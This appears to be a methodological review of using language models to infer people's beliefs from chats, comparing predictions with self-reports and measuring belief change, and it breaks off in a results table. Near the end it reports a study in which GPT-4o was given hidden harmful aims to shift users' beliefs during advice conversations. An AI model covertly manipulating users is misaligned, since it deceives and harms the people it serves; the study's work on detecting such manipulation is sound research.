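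In the November 2026 version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 of the questions without seeing the answer it was predicting. The researchers had removed 27 other questions that nearly duplicated something the interviewer asked, such as which party the person identified with. Including those questions would have raised the accuracy of predictions from the interviews by about three percentage points.

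| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Accuracy ÷ 79.5% | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% | 44% | below 0 |
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics, including party and ideology | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% | 49% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
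| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The third column divides each prediction's score by people's own consistency. Predictions from interviews reach 69.4/79.5, or 87%, but giving everyone the most common answer already reaches 75%. The last column shows how much of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency each prediction closes. For interviews, this is (69.4 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3) = 50%.

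The 2024 version's headline used the scale that gives higher scores, reporting that simulations built with GPT-4o reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did. On the newer version's 150 questions, GPT-4o's predictions from interviews are 65.6% accurate, which is 83% on that scale but closes only 31% of the gap. The change from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 therefore looks small on that scale but large as a share of the gap closed. GPT-4o was 56.2% accurate when given only demographics, which is worse than predicting the most common answer for everyone.

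A score above 79.5% is possible, because people's second answers contain noise too. Suppose people give their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88% of the time, independently on each occasion. They would give the same answer twice 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), but a judge who knew their usual answer would predict their second answer correctly 88% of the time.

Many of the 150 questions aren't about opinions. The interviews helped most with facts about people's lives and with self-descriptions, such as how healthy or religious they are. For 200 participants, Claude also marked whether the transcript stated the person's answer to each question or implied it.

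| Type of question | Number | Accuracy from demographics | Accuracy from interview | Own retest | Stated in interview | Stated or implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and votes | 67 | 62% | 67% | 78% | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 30 | 61% | 65% | 79% | 1% | 24% |
| Self-descriptions | 18 | 45% | 66% | 76% | 16% | 72% |
| Facts and behaviour | 35 | 65% | 80% | 85% | 32% | 70% |

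Roughly two thirds of the interviews' advantage over demographics comes from the 53 questions in the bottom two rows. On political attitudes, the advantage is only about five points. A transcript will therefore probably help less with labelling beliefs or attitudes than it does overall.

Across all the questions, participants stated about one answer in ten (10.5%) in their interviews, and stated or implied about four in ten (41.4%). Some of the implied answers rest on what the person said about the subject, such as one participant's remark about banks, "I don't really trust them", for a question about confidence in banks. Others rest on the person's membership of a group. For a question about the death penalty, the supporting passage was a participant's self-description as "very liberal or progressive", which predicts a view on the death penalty only because of what liberals usually think.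 Where the transcript neither stated nor implied the answer, predictions from interviews were still about five points more accurate than predictions from demographics, so the model was also using weaker clues.

Another way to tell reading from guessing is to look at cases where the two give different answers. When the model's prediction from an interview differed from the prediction based on demographics, the interview prediction matched the person's answer 59% of the time and the demographic prediction only about a quarter of the time, so the model was using real information about individuals. Over all questions, though, the interview predictions agreed slightly more often with the demographic predictions (72%) than with the person's answers (69%). When the model was also given the person's other survey answers, its predictions agreed with the demographic predictions 69% of the time and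 with the person's answers 73% of the time.

A model's probabilities should be checked as carefully as its accuracy. Park and colleagues had the model give a probability for each possible answer, and scored these with the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the probabilities and people's actual answers. The predictions from demographics were very well calibrated, so answers given a probability of 60% were right about 60% of the time. But they improved on forecasting the sample's overall distribution of answers for everyone by only 3%, compared with 21% for predictions from interviews and 28% for predictions from interviews and survey answers together. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If 55% of people would say yes, a forecaster who gives everyone a 55% chance of saying yes is perfectly calibrated but can't tell any two people apart.

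When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Accuracy was 68.7% when they replaced the interviews with bullet-point summaries, so most of the useful information was in what people said rather than how they said it. But even a fifth of an interview is about 1,300 words on many subjects, far more than the rent-control user wrote.

A conventional classifier made much poorer use of the same interviews. Trained on a numerical summary of the transcripts, it was 61.6% accurate, about the same as with demographics alone (62.1%). With demographics and people's other survey answers, it reached 72.6%, but this required training on about 840 other participants' answers to each question. Accuracy fell to 69.8% with 200 participants and 57.6% with 25. A language model is therefore most useful when the evidence is free text and nobody has collected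 answers to learn from.

An open model, Qwen3.5-27B, made the strongest predictions after the researchers trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions. Using interviews and survey answers, it reached 75.2%, or 79% of the gap. When trained the same way with only demographics, it reached 62.2%, so nearly all of its advantage came from information about the individual.

### Why accurate labels can still misdescribe a population

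Labels that are fairly accurate for individuals can still misrepresent a population, because they can vary less than people's real answers. In Park and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of answers predicted from interviews was 0.84 times that of the real answers, and for predictions from demographics it was 0.70 times. Some loss of variation is normal, because two people with similar transcripts will get the same prediction even if their opinions differ. The conventional classifier reduced variation about as much as the interview predictions did (0.85).

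The predictions also made attitudes look more closely connected than they are. Ignoring the sign, the correlation between participants' real answers to two questions averaged 0.12, compared with 0.24 for answers predicted from interviews and 0.36 for answers predicted from demographics. The limits of prediction don't fully explain this, because the conventional classifier's correlations were about 1.45 times as strong as the real ones, while those from interviews were about twice as strong. One likely cause is that the model relied too much on people's politics. Its predicted answers on political and social questions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the ideology it attributed to each person, compared with 0.26 between people's real answers and their real ideology. An analyst who treated the predictions as survey data would conclude that Americans are more consistently liberal or conservative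 than they are.

Predictions of how people respond to an experiment can be less accurate. Across five experiments, simulations that used both interviews and survey answers exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. In economic games played for real money, where no participant had said how they would play, adding interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions.

None of these errors would show up if an analyst merely ran the model again. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues repeated the predictions from interviews, and the model gave the same answer 96% of the time. The participants themselves repeated their answers 80% of the time. A program that gives everyone the commonest answer would agree with itself 100% of the time, so the 96% shows only that the model's predictions contain little random error. (Some of the researchers have since founded companies that sell AI simulations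 of people, although they report several of these failures prominently.)

### Guessing politics from other subjects

The study by Lee and colleagues shows how well a model can guess people's political affiliation from clues that don't state it. On Debate.org, they used 3,511 people who identified themselves as Republicans or Democrats. On Reddit, where users seldom state a party, they used about 2,000 people whose comments had won approval in a conservative or a Democratic forum. The Reddit labels are less direct than self-reports, and probably select committed partisans, who are easier to identify.

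Lee and colleagues combined GPT-4o's most confident inferences for each user. The combined inferences reached F-scores of 69 on Debate.org and 80 on Reddit using only texts outside the politics category, compared with 75 and 83 using political texts. Religion was almost as revealing as politics on Debate.org, at 74, whereas sports, music, fashion and films revealed less. Some of the helpful words, such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", had no obvious political content. The researchers warn that people could therefore reveal their politics through harmless-looking posts, and that campaigns could use this to target them.

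A model that infers people's party well can still be poor at inferring a particular belief. Suppose users are split evenly between the parties, and that 70% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats believe rent control cuts supply. If a model infers the right party 80% of the time and assigns each user the majority view of that party, it will be right about the belief 59% of the time. That is only four percentage points better than labelling everybody a believer, which would be right 55% of the time. All the model's errors fall on people who disagree with most of their party or whose party it got wrong.

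### Who people are and what else they think

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compared a person's other opinions with their demographics as a basis for labelling their beliefs. It used votes by 5,775 Debate.org users on which side of a debate they agreed with. Nine small open models, given some or none of this information, predicted each user's most recent fifth of votes. The researchers removed earlier votes whose wording was very similar to the one being predicted.

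| Information about the user | Average F-score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5 |
| Demographics | 56.0 |
| Earlier votes | 56.5 |
| Both | 57.8 |

On average, users' earlier votes were barely more useful than their demographics, but this varied by subject. Demographics gave most of the improvement for politics and religion, while earlier votes helped more with subjects such as cars and travel, where opinions depend less on a person's group. Adding information sometimes made predictions worse. For music, models did worse with demographics than with no information about the user.

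Park and colleagues found a much larger advantage for other opinions, with survey answers raising accuracy to 69.3%, compared with 60.4% for demographics. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Claude Opus 5.5 is far more capable than the models that Malone and colleagues tested, the best of which scored 63.5 with both kinds of information. It also had well over a hundred answers per person, many on closely related subjects, while the Debate.org users had an average of 16 earlier votes on miscellaneous topics.

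Both studies also counted some of the person's own opinions as "demographics". Malone and colleagues gave the models users' stated political and religious ideology, and Park and colleagues included ideology and party. Adding the person's other opinions would probably have seemed more useful if the comparison had been with age, gender and education alone.

An earlier opinion is evidence about the individual, but predicting another belief from it still relies on how often the two go together in other people. A model could mislabel someone who opposes rent control purely on principle as believing that it reduces the supply of housing.

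### The baselines to report

Any claim that a model can infer beliefs from conversations should come with the accuracy of simpler methods on the same users and questions.

| Comparison | What the model shows by doing better |
|---|---|
| Random choice among the labels | Very little, if one answer is much commoner than the others |
| The commonest answer, taken from other people | It knows more than what most people believe |
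| The same model with only the user's demographics | It has learned something from the text beyond the user's stated group |
| The same model with a chat by someone else from that group | It depends on this user's words |
| The same model without the messages that state the belief | It can infer the belief from other remarks |
| A simple classifier trained on other people's answers | The language model is worth its cost |

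Researchers should also ask at least some users the same questions again, to measure how often people repeat their own answers. They should then report what share of the gap between the best simple method's accuracy and that repeat rate the model closes. A raw accuracy of 70% could be excellent for a question on which people split evenly and often change their answers, or useless for one on which 70% of people agree.

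Researchers should report a model's accuracy separately for people whose beliefs differ from their group's majority. If 70 of 100 tenants doubt that rent control cuts supply and the other 30 believe it does, labelling everyone a doubter is 70% accurate but wrong about every believer. A model that correctly labels 60 of the doubters and 18 of the believers is 78% accurate, which is only eight points better overall, but it is right about 60% of the people whom the majority label gets wrong.

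Researchers should report results separately for chats that human annotators marked "no evidence". If a model does no better than the group guess on these chats, researchers should drop its labels for them, however confident the model is. If it does clearly better, either the annotators missed a clue in the text or the answer has leaked into the model's input, for example through a stored profile of the user.

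## Checking labels against what people say they believe

Researchers can calculate a model's accuracy only if they have the users' own answers, and many studies never collect them. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centres, is a typical recent example. Two annotators with engineering backgrounds agreed on criteria and labelled 300 posts as favourable, neutral or against. The researchers treated those labels as the truth when choosing a language model to label the rest. One criterion counts a post reporting a data centre's rejection as "against". The annotators, and any model that matched them perfectly, would therefore mislabel a resident who shared that news with regret.

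Other studies use a stand-in for the author's view. In *Stay Tuned*, Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) tested models on tweets by members of the US Congress, and assumed that members favour their own party's presidential candidate and oppose the other. This is probably true of most members, but a model could match every label by recognizing the author's party and ignoring the rest of the tweet. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2025) used a language model to extract voting behaviour from social media accounts and estimate each state's vote in 2020. They report that its labels tend to agree with those of human raters. Comparing the estimates with election results would help check the totals, but not the individual labels, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

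### Running a validation

A direct check needs a validation sample, a random subset of conversations for which the researcher also asks the person what they believe. The researcher should draw it from all the conversations the labels will apply to, including those that seem to reveal nothing. If the labels describe views on rent control, for example, sampling only chats that express a clear opinion about it would make the labels look more accurate than they are.

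The question should use the same wording and scale as the label, as in the rent-control specification, and offer a "no opinion" option. If the user were asked instead whether they support rent control, the label and the answer could differ even though both were correct.

People should report their beliefs within minutes of writing the text. But asking before the chat may make users think about the subject, and answers given afterwards will reflect any change the chat caused. One solution is to ask a random half of users beforehand and everyone afterwards. If the two halves write differently, the early question has affected the chats. Whoever assigns the labels must not see the answers.

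Some users will refuse to take part, and they may differ from those who agree. *@Who?* raises this problem for studies that link surveys to Twitter, where only some respondents share their account names. Researchers who already have permission to analyse everyone's chats can partly check for such differences by comparing the labels of users who answered with those of users who didn't.

The sample must be large enough to measure accuracy in each category, not just overall. If 400 users answer and 80% of the labels match their answers, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. But if only 14% of users doubt the claim, the sample contains 56 doubters, and an accuracy of 60% among them has a margin of about 13 points. Researchers can oversample people with rare views, as long as they weight the results before describing the whole population.

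Researchers should report recall and precision for each category. Recall is the share of people with a given self-report who receive the matching label. Precision is the share of people with a given label whose self-report matches it.

Good results for one belief don't guarantee good results for another. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) cites a study by Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching that used a language model to repeat 27 annotation tasks from published research. Median accuracy was 85%, but precision or recall was below 50% on nine tasks. The study compared the model's labels with human labels, and there is no reason to expect more consistent results against self-reports.

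### Tweets beside survey answers

Joseph and colleagues' 2021 study is still a good model for such a validation, although people did the labelling and the data come from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers used an online survey of Americans that ran repeatedly from April 2020, with about 20,000 respondents each time. About 14% of respondents gave a Twitter account name. After removing names that obviously belonged to somebody else, the researchers had 15,160 accounts, about half of which had ever tweeted.

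They studied four targets: Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and COVID-19 vaccines. For each target, they grouped users by survey answer (pro, anti or neutral) and by how often the users tweeted about the target. They took up to 40 users from each group and one tweet per user. This produced 1,372 tweets from 1,129 users, linked to 1,961 survey responses.

Five of the researchers labelled the tweets themselves, because showing the tweets to crowd workers could have exposed the respondents' identities. Two people labelled each tweet as pro, anti or neutral, and a third settled disagreements. Annotators also rated their confidence, and used "very confident" only for tweets that stated a position outright.

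Agreement depended heavily on this confidence. When both annotators were very confident, they agreed on almost every tweet. When only one was, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 across targets. Neither annotator was very confident on 61% of the lockdown tweets, and alpha for those was 0.40. Some tweets were hard to label because they concerned a consequence of lockdowns rather than the policy. For example, parents complained that teaching children at home was exhausting, though many of them supported lockdowns.

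The researchers then compared the labels with the survey answers, leaving out tweets for which either annotator was "not at all" confident. People whose survey answers were anti-Trump, pro-mask, pro-vaccine, or either for or against lockdowns almost always got the matching label. Neutral respondents were almost never labelled neutral on any of the four targets. When neutral respondents were excluded, about 30% of the users labelled pro-vaccine or pro-mask, and about 25% of those labelled anti-Trump, had given the opposite answer in the survey. Labels of pro-Trump, anti-mask, anti-vaccine and anti-lockdown were right more than 90% of the time.

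The result for neutrals is partly due to how the researchers defined "neutral". On vaccines, it included everyone who was "somewhat likely" or "somewhat unlikely" to get vaccinated, which helps explain why it covered 44% of respondents. On lockdowns, the researchers added up answers about four restrictions, each scored from 1 to 4, and required at least 14 points for "pro". Someone who approved of all four, but not strongly, would score 12 and count as neutral. An annotator who labeled that person pro-lockdown would be right in the ordinary sense, but the comparison would count the label as an error.

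### How the sample changes the error rates

The share of pro-vaccine labels on Twitter that are wrong may differ from the 30% figure, because Joseph and colleagues sampled similar numbers of pro and anti users, whereas the survey had three times as many people for vaccines as against them. Sampling similar numbers raises the share of pro labels that are wrong and lowers the share of anti labels that are wrong.

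Suppose that annotators correctly label 95% of pro users and 59% of anti users, and give the rest the opposite label. These rates roughly reproduce the published results in a sample with equal numbers of each. The other columns apply the same rates to the proportions in the survey, still without neutrals.

| | Equal groups | Vaccines in the survey | Masks in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of pro users to anti users | 50 to 50 | 43 to 14 | 66 to 15 |
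| "Pro" labels that are wrong | 30% | 12% | 9% |
| "Anti" labels that are wrong | 8% | 21% | 27% |

The annotators are equally skilled in all three columns, but the label that looks less reliable in the balanced sample is more reliable in the survey's proportions. The overall result is much worse when neutral respondents are included. If annotators assigned all of them to a side, only about half of all the vaccine labels would match the survey. These figures are rough, partly because people who tweet about vaccines may differ from the respondents as a whole.

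### Why the labels and the answers differed

Timing, one of the causes that Joseph and colleagues identified, clearly mattered. Most of the survey answers about masks date from May and June 2020, when official guidance was still changing, but most tweets about masks came from July onwards. Most of the vaccine tweets were about people getting vaccinated. Someone could sincerely say in the survey that they were extremely unlikely to get a vaccine and then, months later, tweet that they had just had one.

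To test whether changes of mind over time explained all the mismatches between tweet labels and survey answers, the researchers also compared each person's answers across two rounds of the survey, over the same intervals. Both kinds of match became less common as the interval grew, but two survey answers matched substantially more often than a label and a survey answer at every interval. If changes of mind were the only cause of mismatches, the two rates should have been similar.

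This is good evidence that time doesn't explain the whole gap, but it doesn't show what share time does explain. The sample's many neutral people probably widen the gap, because they can give a neutral answer in both surveys but their tweets almost never get a neutral label. People also tweet most around events such as elections and vaccination drives, when opinions may change faster than usual.

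The two methods also measure different things. The survey asked everyone at regular intervals, whereas people tweet when they have something to say, perhaps mostly after making up their minds. The survey categories combined several concepts, including belief and behaviour. A respondent counted as anti-mask for saying that masks were ineffective or for not following advice to wear one, so someone who believed that masks work but didn't wear one could be counted as anti-mask.

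Annotators' mistakes also contributed. Their instructions were to always make a best guess, so they could infer that someone was pro-vaccine from a tweet supporting masks, since the two views usually go together. This base-rate guess mislabels anyone who supports masks but refuses the vaccine.

The mismatches consistently made people look more liberal on Twitter than in the survey. The researchers suggest that people may hesitate to express some views on a site whose users lean left. But the annotators could have produced the same pattern by assuming that most people on Twitter are liberal. Asking the users what their own tweets meant would have helped distinguish these explanations.

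### Comparisons with language models

Later studies have compared language models' labels with self-reports, though seldom for beliefs. Hong and colleagues, who work at a text-analytics company, had GPT-4.1 predict how about 10,000 baseball fans had rated a day at the ballpark from 0 to 10. The conditions were close to ideal because each fan was asked to explain the rating in writing immediately after giving it, so the text was clearly about the rating.

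The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.82. About 36% were exactly right and 67% were within one point. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because nearly half the fans gave a 9 or 10. If half of the fans in the 7–8 band gave an 8, predicting 9 for everyone would be within one point for 62% of all fans. The correlation is better evidence that the model learned something from the text, since predicting the same rating for everyone would produce no correlation.

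On average, the predictions were about one point too low. Hong and colleagues argue that fans rate the whole day but explain their rating by describing whatever stood out, such as a long queue, even when they gave a 10. They acknowledge that language models also tend not to choose ratings at the ends of a scale. That could explain why predictions were 1.2 points too high for fans who gave 0 to 2 and 0.8 too low for those who gave 9 or 10. It doesn't explain why predictions were also 1.2 points too low for fans who gave 3 to 6, so the explanations, or the model's reading of them, probably do overemphasize complaints. Similarly, a user's remarks about rent control could overstate their doubts if they wanted help with those doubts.

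The model gave the same prediction on 87% of texts across three runs, so repeating the runs did not reveal the one-point bias.

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o's guesses about party on data containing only Republicans and Democrats, so the model could not make the most common error in the Twitter study, assigning a side to someone who hadn't taken one. They also checked the Reddit data by having five annotators guess users' parties from sampled comments. The annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.58, yet the majority's guess matched the user's political community 92% of the time, while individual annotators averaged 85%. Majority labels can therefore be accurate even when agreement is moderate, provided the annotators make different mistakes.

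### When authors label their own text

If people label their own messages, researchers can find out whether readers misunderstood the text or the text didn't reflect what the author thought. Most of this evidence concerns emotions.

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or "neutral". Six annotators and five language models then labelled the same posts. For individual emotions, agreement (kappa) between the majority label and the writer's own ranged from 0 to 0.45. Average F-scores were 40 out of 100 for the models, 32 for annotators of the writer's age group, gender and race, and 28 for annotators who differed on at least two of these. Telling the models the writer's demographics made almost no practical difference.

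Readers did well when a post named its emotion, such as by using the word "happy", but badly on posts such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its author had marked as expressing love, excitement and optimism. Some authors also marked posts as neutral despite obviously emotional wording. Since the question was what the post expressed, these disagreements are mainly about how to read it. But some authors may have forgotten what they meant, since posts could be up to a year old.

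In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 participants played customers in invented situations and wrote to what they thought was a chatbot, though a person was typing the replies. Each participant later labelled the emotions in their first conversation, and three annotators labelled the same 838 messages. Agreement (alpha) was 0.61 among the annotators but averaged 0.21 between an annotator and the participant.

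Annotators can agree with each other about an emotion that the participant doesn't report. Their alpha was highest for gratitude, at 0.96. But of the messages that either an annotator or the participant marked as grateful, both marked only 28%, and the annotator alone marked 56%. Participants reported gratitude in about a third of the messages where an annotator saw it. The annotators were probably responding to phrases such as "thank you", which people also write out of habit. An annotator could misread the rent-control user's thanks in the same way.

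Conversely, when anyone marked relief, fear or admiration, it was usually only the participant. These feelings often left no trace that annotators recognized.

The low scores shouldn't be taken as estimates for belief labels. Emotions pass quickly, and labels such as joy and excitement overlap, so two people can describe the same feeling differently. The customers were also acting, so it is unclear whose emotions they reported. A belief label can refer to one exact proposition with a few ordered answers, which should make agreement easier, but users often have no reason to mention a belief, which makes agreement harder. With beliefs too, readers probably do best with explicit statements and can agree closely about a polite phrase that tells them little about the writer.

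Hong and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Glazier, Boydstun and Feezell asked survey respondents to sort their own open-ended answers into categories. The respondents' choices agreed with those of trained coders at a kappa of only 0.46. People may therefore categorize their own answers differently than a researcher would, even right after giving them.

### Imagining someone's view or asking for it

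A common piece of advice is to put yourself in the other person's position. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested this advice in 25 experiments. Participants did tasks such as judging emotions from faces, spotting lies or predicting their partner's opinions of products. Some were told to adopt the other person's perspective. In a separate survey about eight of the tasks, 68% of people expected this instruction to improve accuracy.

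The researchers found no consistent improvement in accuracy, which was slightly lower overall. The instruction made people rely less on their own views and sometimes made them more confident, but what they used instead was no more accurate. In the final experiment, learning the other person's perspective through conversation did increase accuracy.

None of these tasks involved reading chat logs, but the result makes it doubtful that telling an annotator to "imagine you are this user" would help, since the annotator would still have the same three messages about rent control. An annotator's confidence isn't a safe substitute for checking with the user either. *Through a Looking Glass, Darkly*, a review of research on how people judge other minds, concludes that asking is the most widely effective method and that people seem largely unable to tell when their method is working. The confidence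 ratings in the Twitter study predicted agreement between annotators, but this doesn't show that they would predict the user's answer.

### Errors in the self-report

A person's own answer can also be wrong, for example because they guessed. If 30% of users have no view on a yes-or-no question and pick an answer at random, the labels can match at most about 85% of all answers on average, because they will miss about half of the random ones.

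Others tend to agree with whatever statement they see, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Researchers can estimate it by giving a random half of the users the opposite statement. Suppose 40% of users believe that rent control reduces supply, the rest believe that it doesn't, and a tenth of each group agrees with anything. Then 46% of the users shown the first statement will agree that rent control reduces supply, and 64% of those shown the opposite will agree that it doesn't. These figures add up to 110%, and the extra 10 points are the people who agree with anything. In a validation, these people can make labels look more accurate than they are if they also agree with the assistant in the chat and an annotator mistakes this for belief.

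Partisans sometimes answer to show support for their side rather than to report a belief, which researchers call expressive responding or partisan cheerleading. *Measurement Gap* describes research that attributes much of the difference between Republicans' and Democrats' knowledge of political facts to how people answer surveys, though other studies dispute this. Graham concludes in *Trump's Big Lie* that people who tell pollsters the 2020 election was stolen mostly do believe it, but calls this a rare confirmed case.

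Even people who say they are certain may not hold a firm belief. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, analysed five surveys in which people answered factual questions, said how certain they were, and answered again later. The topics included climate change, vaccine side effects and the COVID-19 death toll. People who had been 100% certain of a correct answer later gave it an average probability of about 95%, while those who had been 100% certain of a wrong answer later gave it about 75%. Wrong answers about uncontroversial science, such as whether electrons are larger than atoms, were about as unstable.

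An average of 75% could mean that everyone was 75% sure, or that half stayed certain while the other half dropped to 50%. In either case, a single answer of "100% certain" is a poor guide to how firmly a particular person holds a false belief.

Graham distinguishes blind guesses from "miseducated" ones, which people work out on the spot from other things they believe. For example, someone may decide that a true story about Trump is false because they think the media invent stories about him. A "don't know" option removes many blind guesses but not the miseducated ones. This complicates validation because a language model that has picked up a user's general outlook might make the same inference and predict the answer correctly. The label and the self-report would then match even though the user had never considered the question before being asked.

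In one of Graham's experiments, respondents practised rating certainty by reading four short descriptions of a person answering a question about petrol prices, guessing how certain that person was, and learning which level fitted best. The exercise took 60 to 90 seconds and made measured misperceptions about 40% more stable over time. It would be easy to add to a validation that asks users for their confidence.

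People can also judge a label directly. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model inferred participants' values from their chats with a chatbot. Participants then compared the model's chart of their values with one based on their questionnaire answers, without knowing which was which. Three quarters thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better, and a quarter chose the model's. One participant admitted misunderstanding some of the questionnaire, and another said that Koreans like her tend to choose middle answers. But a participant who preferred the questionnaire's chart pointed out that the chatbot had seen only small parts of her. Choosing between charts is itself a self-report, and people may prefer the more flattering one.

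### What a mismatch can show

If an annotator says that the rent-control user believes the policy reduces supply and the user says otherwise, the disagreement alone doesn't show who is wrong. To narrow it down, the researcher could ask what the user meant by the message and repeat the original question a week later.

| What disagrees | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The label and the user's account of the message | The reader misunderstood the text | The user meant "that makes sense" only as thanks |
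| The user's account of the message and their private answer | The user wrote something they don't believe, or left out what they do | The essay was an assignment |
| The private answer and the same answer a week later | The answer was a guess, or the user changed their mind | The user had never thought about housing supply |
| The label and the private answer, but nothing else | The label and the question concern different claims or moments | The label describes the opening message and the answer came after the essay |

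The user's account of a message can be wrong. People may reinterpret what they wrote to fit the answer they have just given, so it is better to ask a random half of the users about the message first.

If labels and survey answers often disagree across a whole sample, the labels can't replace the survey question, whatever the cause. They could still accurately describe what people said, which is all that some studies need. If nearly all the mismatches fall on one group, as they did for neutral respondents on Twitter, the labels will also misrepresent how opinion is divided, and adding more conversations won't correct this.

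A match between a label and a person's own answer is weaker evidence when most people give that answer, because guessing the most common answer would usually match too. The most informative matches are therefore with users who disagree with their group's usual view and give the same answer when asked again later.

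## Measuring belief change within a conversation

The rent-control specification calls for one label for the person's belief just before the first message and another for their belief just after the last. An annotator might reasonably mark 40–100% for the first and 20–100% for the second, which together allow anything from a fall of 80 percentage points to a rise of 60. Change is harder to measure than belief at a single moment because it is the difference between two uncertain quantities, and that difference is usually small within a single chat.

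Some errors do cancel. In the first section's algebra, the change between two labels is

L₂ − L₁ = (b₂ − b₁) + (d₂ − d₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

If annotators mistake a question copied from a worksheet for the user's own view, and the mistake raises both labels equally, d₁ and d₂ cancel and the measured change is still right. Polite assent is more harmful because it usually comes at the end, so it affects only d₂ and looks like a change of mind. Random errors don't cancel, because each label has its own random error.

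### The reliability of a difference

Suppose that ratings before and after a chat have the same variance σ² and the same reliability ρ, that they correlate at r, and that the random errors in the two ratings are unrelated. The variance of the difference is then 2σ²(1 − r), of which 2σ²(1 − ρ) is random error. The reliability of the difference is therefore

1 − (1 − ρ)/(1 − r) = (ρ − r)/(1 − r)

If each rating has a reliability of 0.80 and the before and after ratings correlate at 0.70, the reliability of the difference between them is 0.10/0.30, or 0.33. Two thirds of the variation in measured change is noise, even though each rating is fairly reliable. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, the standard deviation is about 11 points for the true changes and about 16 for the error in the difference, so a person's rating may fall by 15 points without any change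 in their belief.

Reliability approaches zero when people's positions hardly move relative to one another, because r then approaches ρ. This is likely in a ten-minute chat. According to Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, Cronbach and Furby argued in 1970 that difference scores are a poor tool in most realistic settings, and Trafimow replied in 2015 that they can be reliable if the original measures are good and people truly change by different amounts. The formula is consistent with both views, since reliability is 0.67 when ρ is still 0.80 but r is only 0.40.

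The average change can be accurate even when reliability is low. If a conversation moved everyone by exactly ten points, the differences between people's measured changes would be pure noise and the reliability would be zero, as *Beyond classical metrics* points out, but the average would still be ten. In the example above, the average change among 400 people has a standard error of about one point. A study can therefore show convincingly that a chatbot shifts opinion even if it can't identify whose opinions shifted.

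Asking two comparable questions each time instead of one would raise the reliability of the difference from 0.33 to 0.50. Memory complicates the calculation, because someone who recalls answering 70 may repeat it, errors included. If the errors in the example correlated at 0.5, they would partly cancel and the reliability would be 0.67. But repeating a remembered number may also conceal a real change.

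### Regression to the mean

Random error also produces change in a predictable direction. An unusually high first rating probably contains some upward error, which is unlikely to recur, so the second rating will on average be lower. The standard way to allow for this is to pull the observed score towards the group's average:

estimated true score = mean + ρ × (observed score − mean)

*Temporal stability and change in manifest intelligence scores* gives the example of a test score of 120 in a group averaging 100, which is expected to fall to 116 on a retest if the correlation between tests is 0.80. Similarly, if users average 50% confidence that rent control cuts supply and one of them says 90%, the same correlation gives about 82% as the best estimate of both that user's real confidence and their answer if asked again. A researcher who selects the users who sound most certain and measures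 their confidence again after they talk to an assistant should therefore expect a drop, even if the assistant discussed an unrelated topic.

First ratings predict change even when nothing happens between the two ratings. If the two ratings have equal variance, the first rating correlates with the change at −√((1 − r)/2), where r is the correlation between the ratings. *Most evidence for the compensation account of cognitive training is unreliable* derives the value for uncorrelated ratings, which is −0.71. For r = 0.70, the value is −0.39.

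A control group that has a conversation about something else corrects for regression to the mean, because its ratings will regress by the same amount. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations between people and language models with earlier experiments in public deliberation. Opinions on its 65 policy questions became more spread out after the conversations (p < 0.01), but not significantly more than in the control group (p = 0.07). The before-and-after figures alone would have suggested that the conversations polarized people, but the comparison with the control group leaves that uncertain.

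### Predicting change from the transcript

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether a model can detect a change in a person's belief. Its dataset, PUPPET, covers 1,035 people in the United States and Britain who asked an AI for everyday advice. Each person chose a question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. One such statement was that investing more is generally beneficial even when the investments are risky. Participants then had 5 to 10 exchanges with GPT-4o and rated their statement again. For most of them, GPT-4o had a hidden aim that was either harmful or helpful to the user.

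Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, but in both directions, so the net movement was only about 3 points. Giving the assistant a hidden harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that people moved towards the harmful belief.

Shen and colleagues first used GPT-4o to apply existing methods for detecting manipulation to every conversation. Of the nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly related to the size of the belief change, and its correlation of 0.137 accounts for about 2% of the variation. The other correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. Manipulative wording is therefore no substitute for evidence about what the user believed afterwards. The detectors may still identify manipulation correctly, since an assistant can try to manipulate someone who isn't persuaded.

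They then gave four language models the transcript, the statement and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. The table also includes results for a rule that predicts no change for anyone, calculated from the study's published averages. RMSE, the root mean squared error, counts large misses more heavily than the average absolute error does.

| Predictor | Correlation with actual change | RMSE | Average absolute error |
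|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | 16.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | 15.6 |
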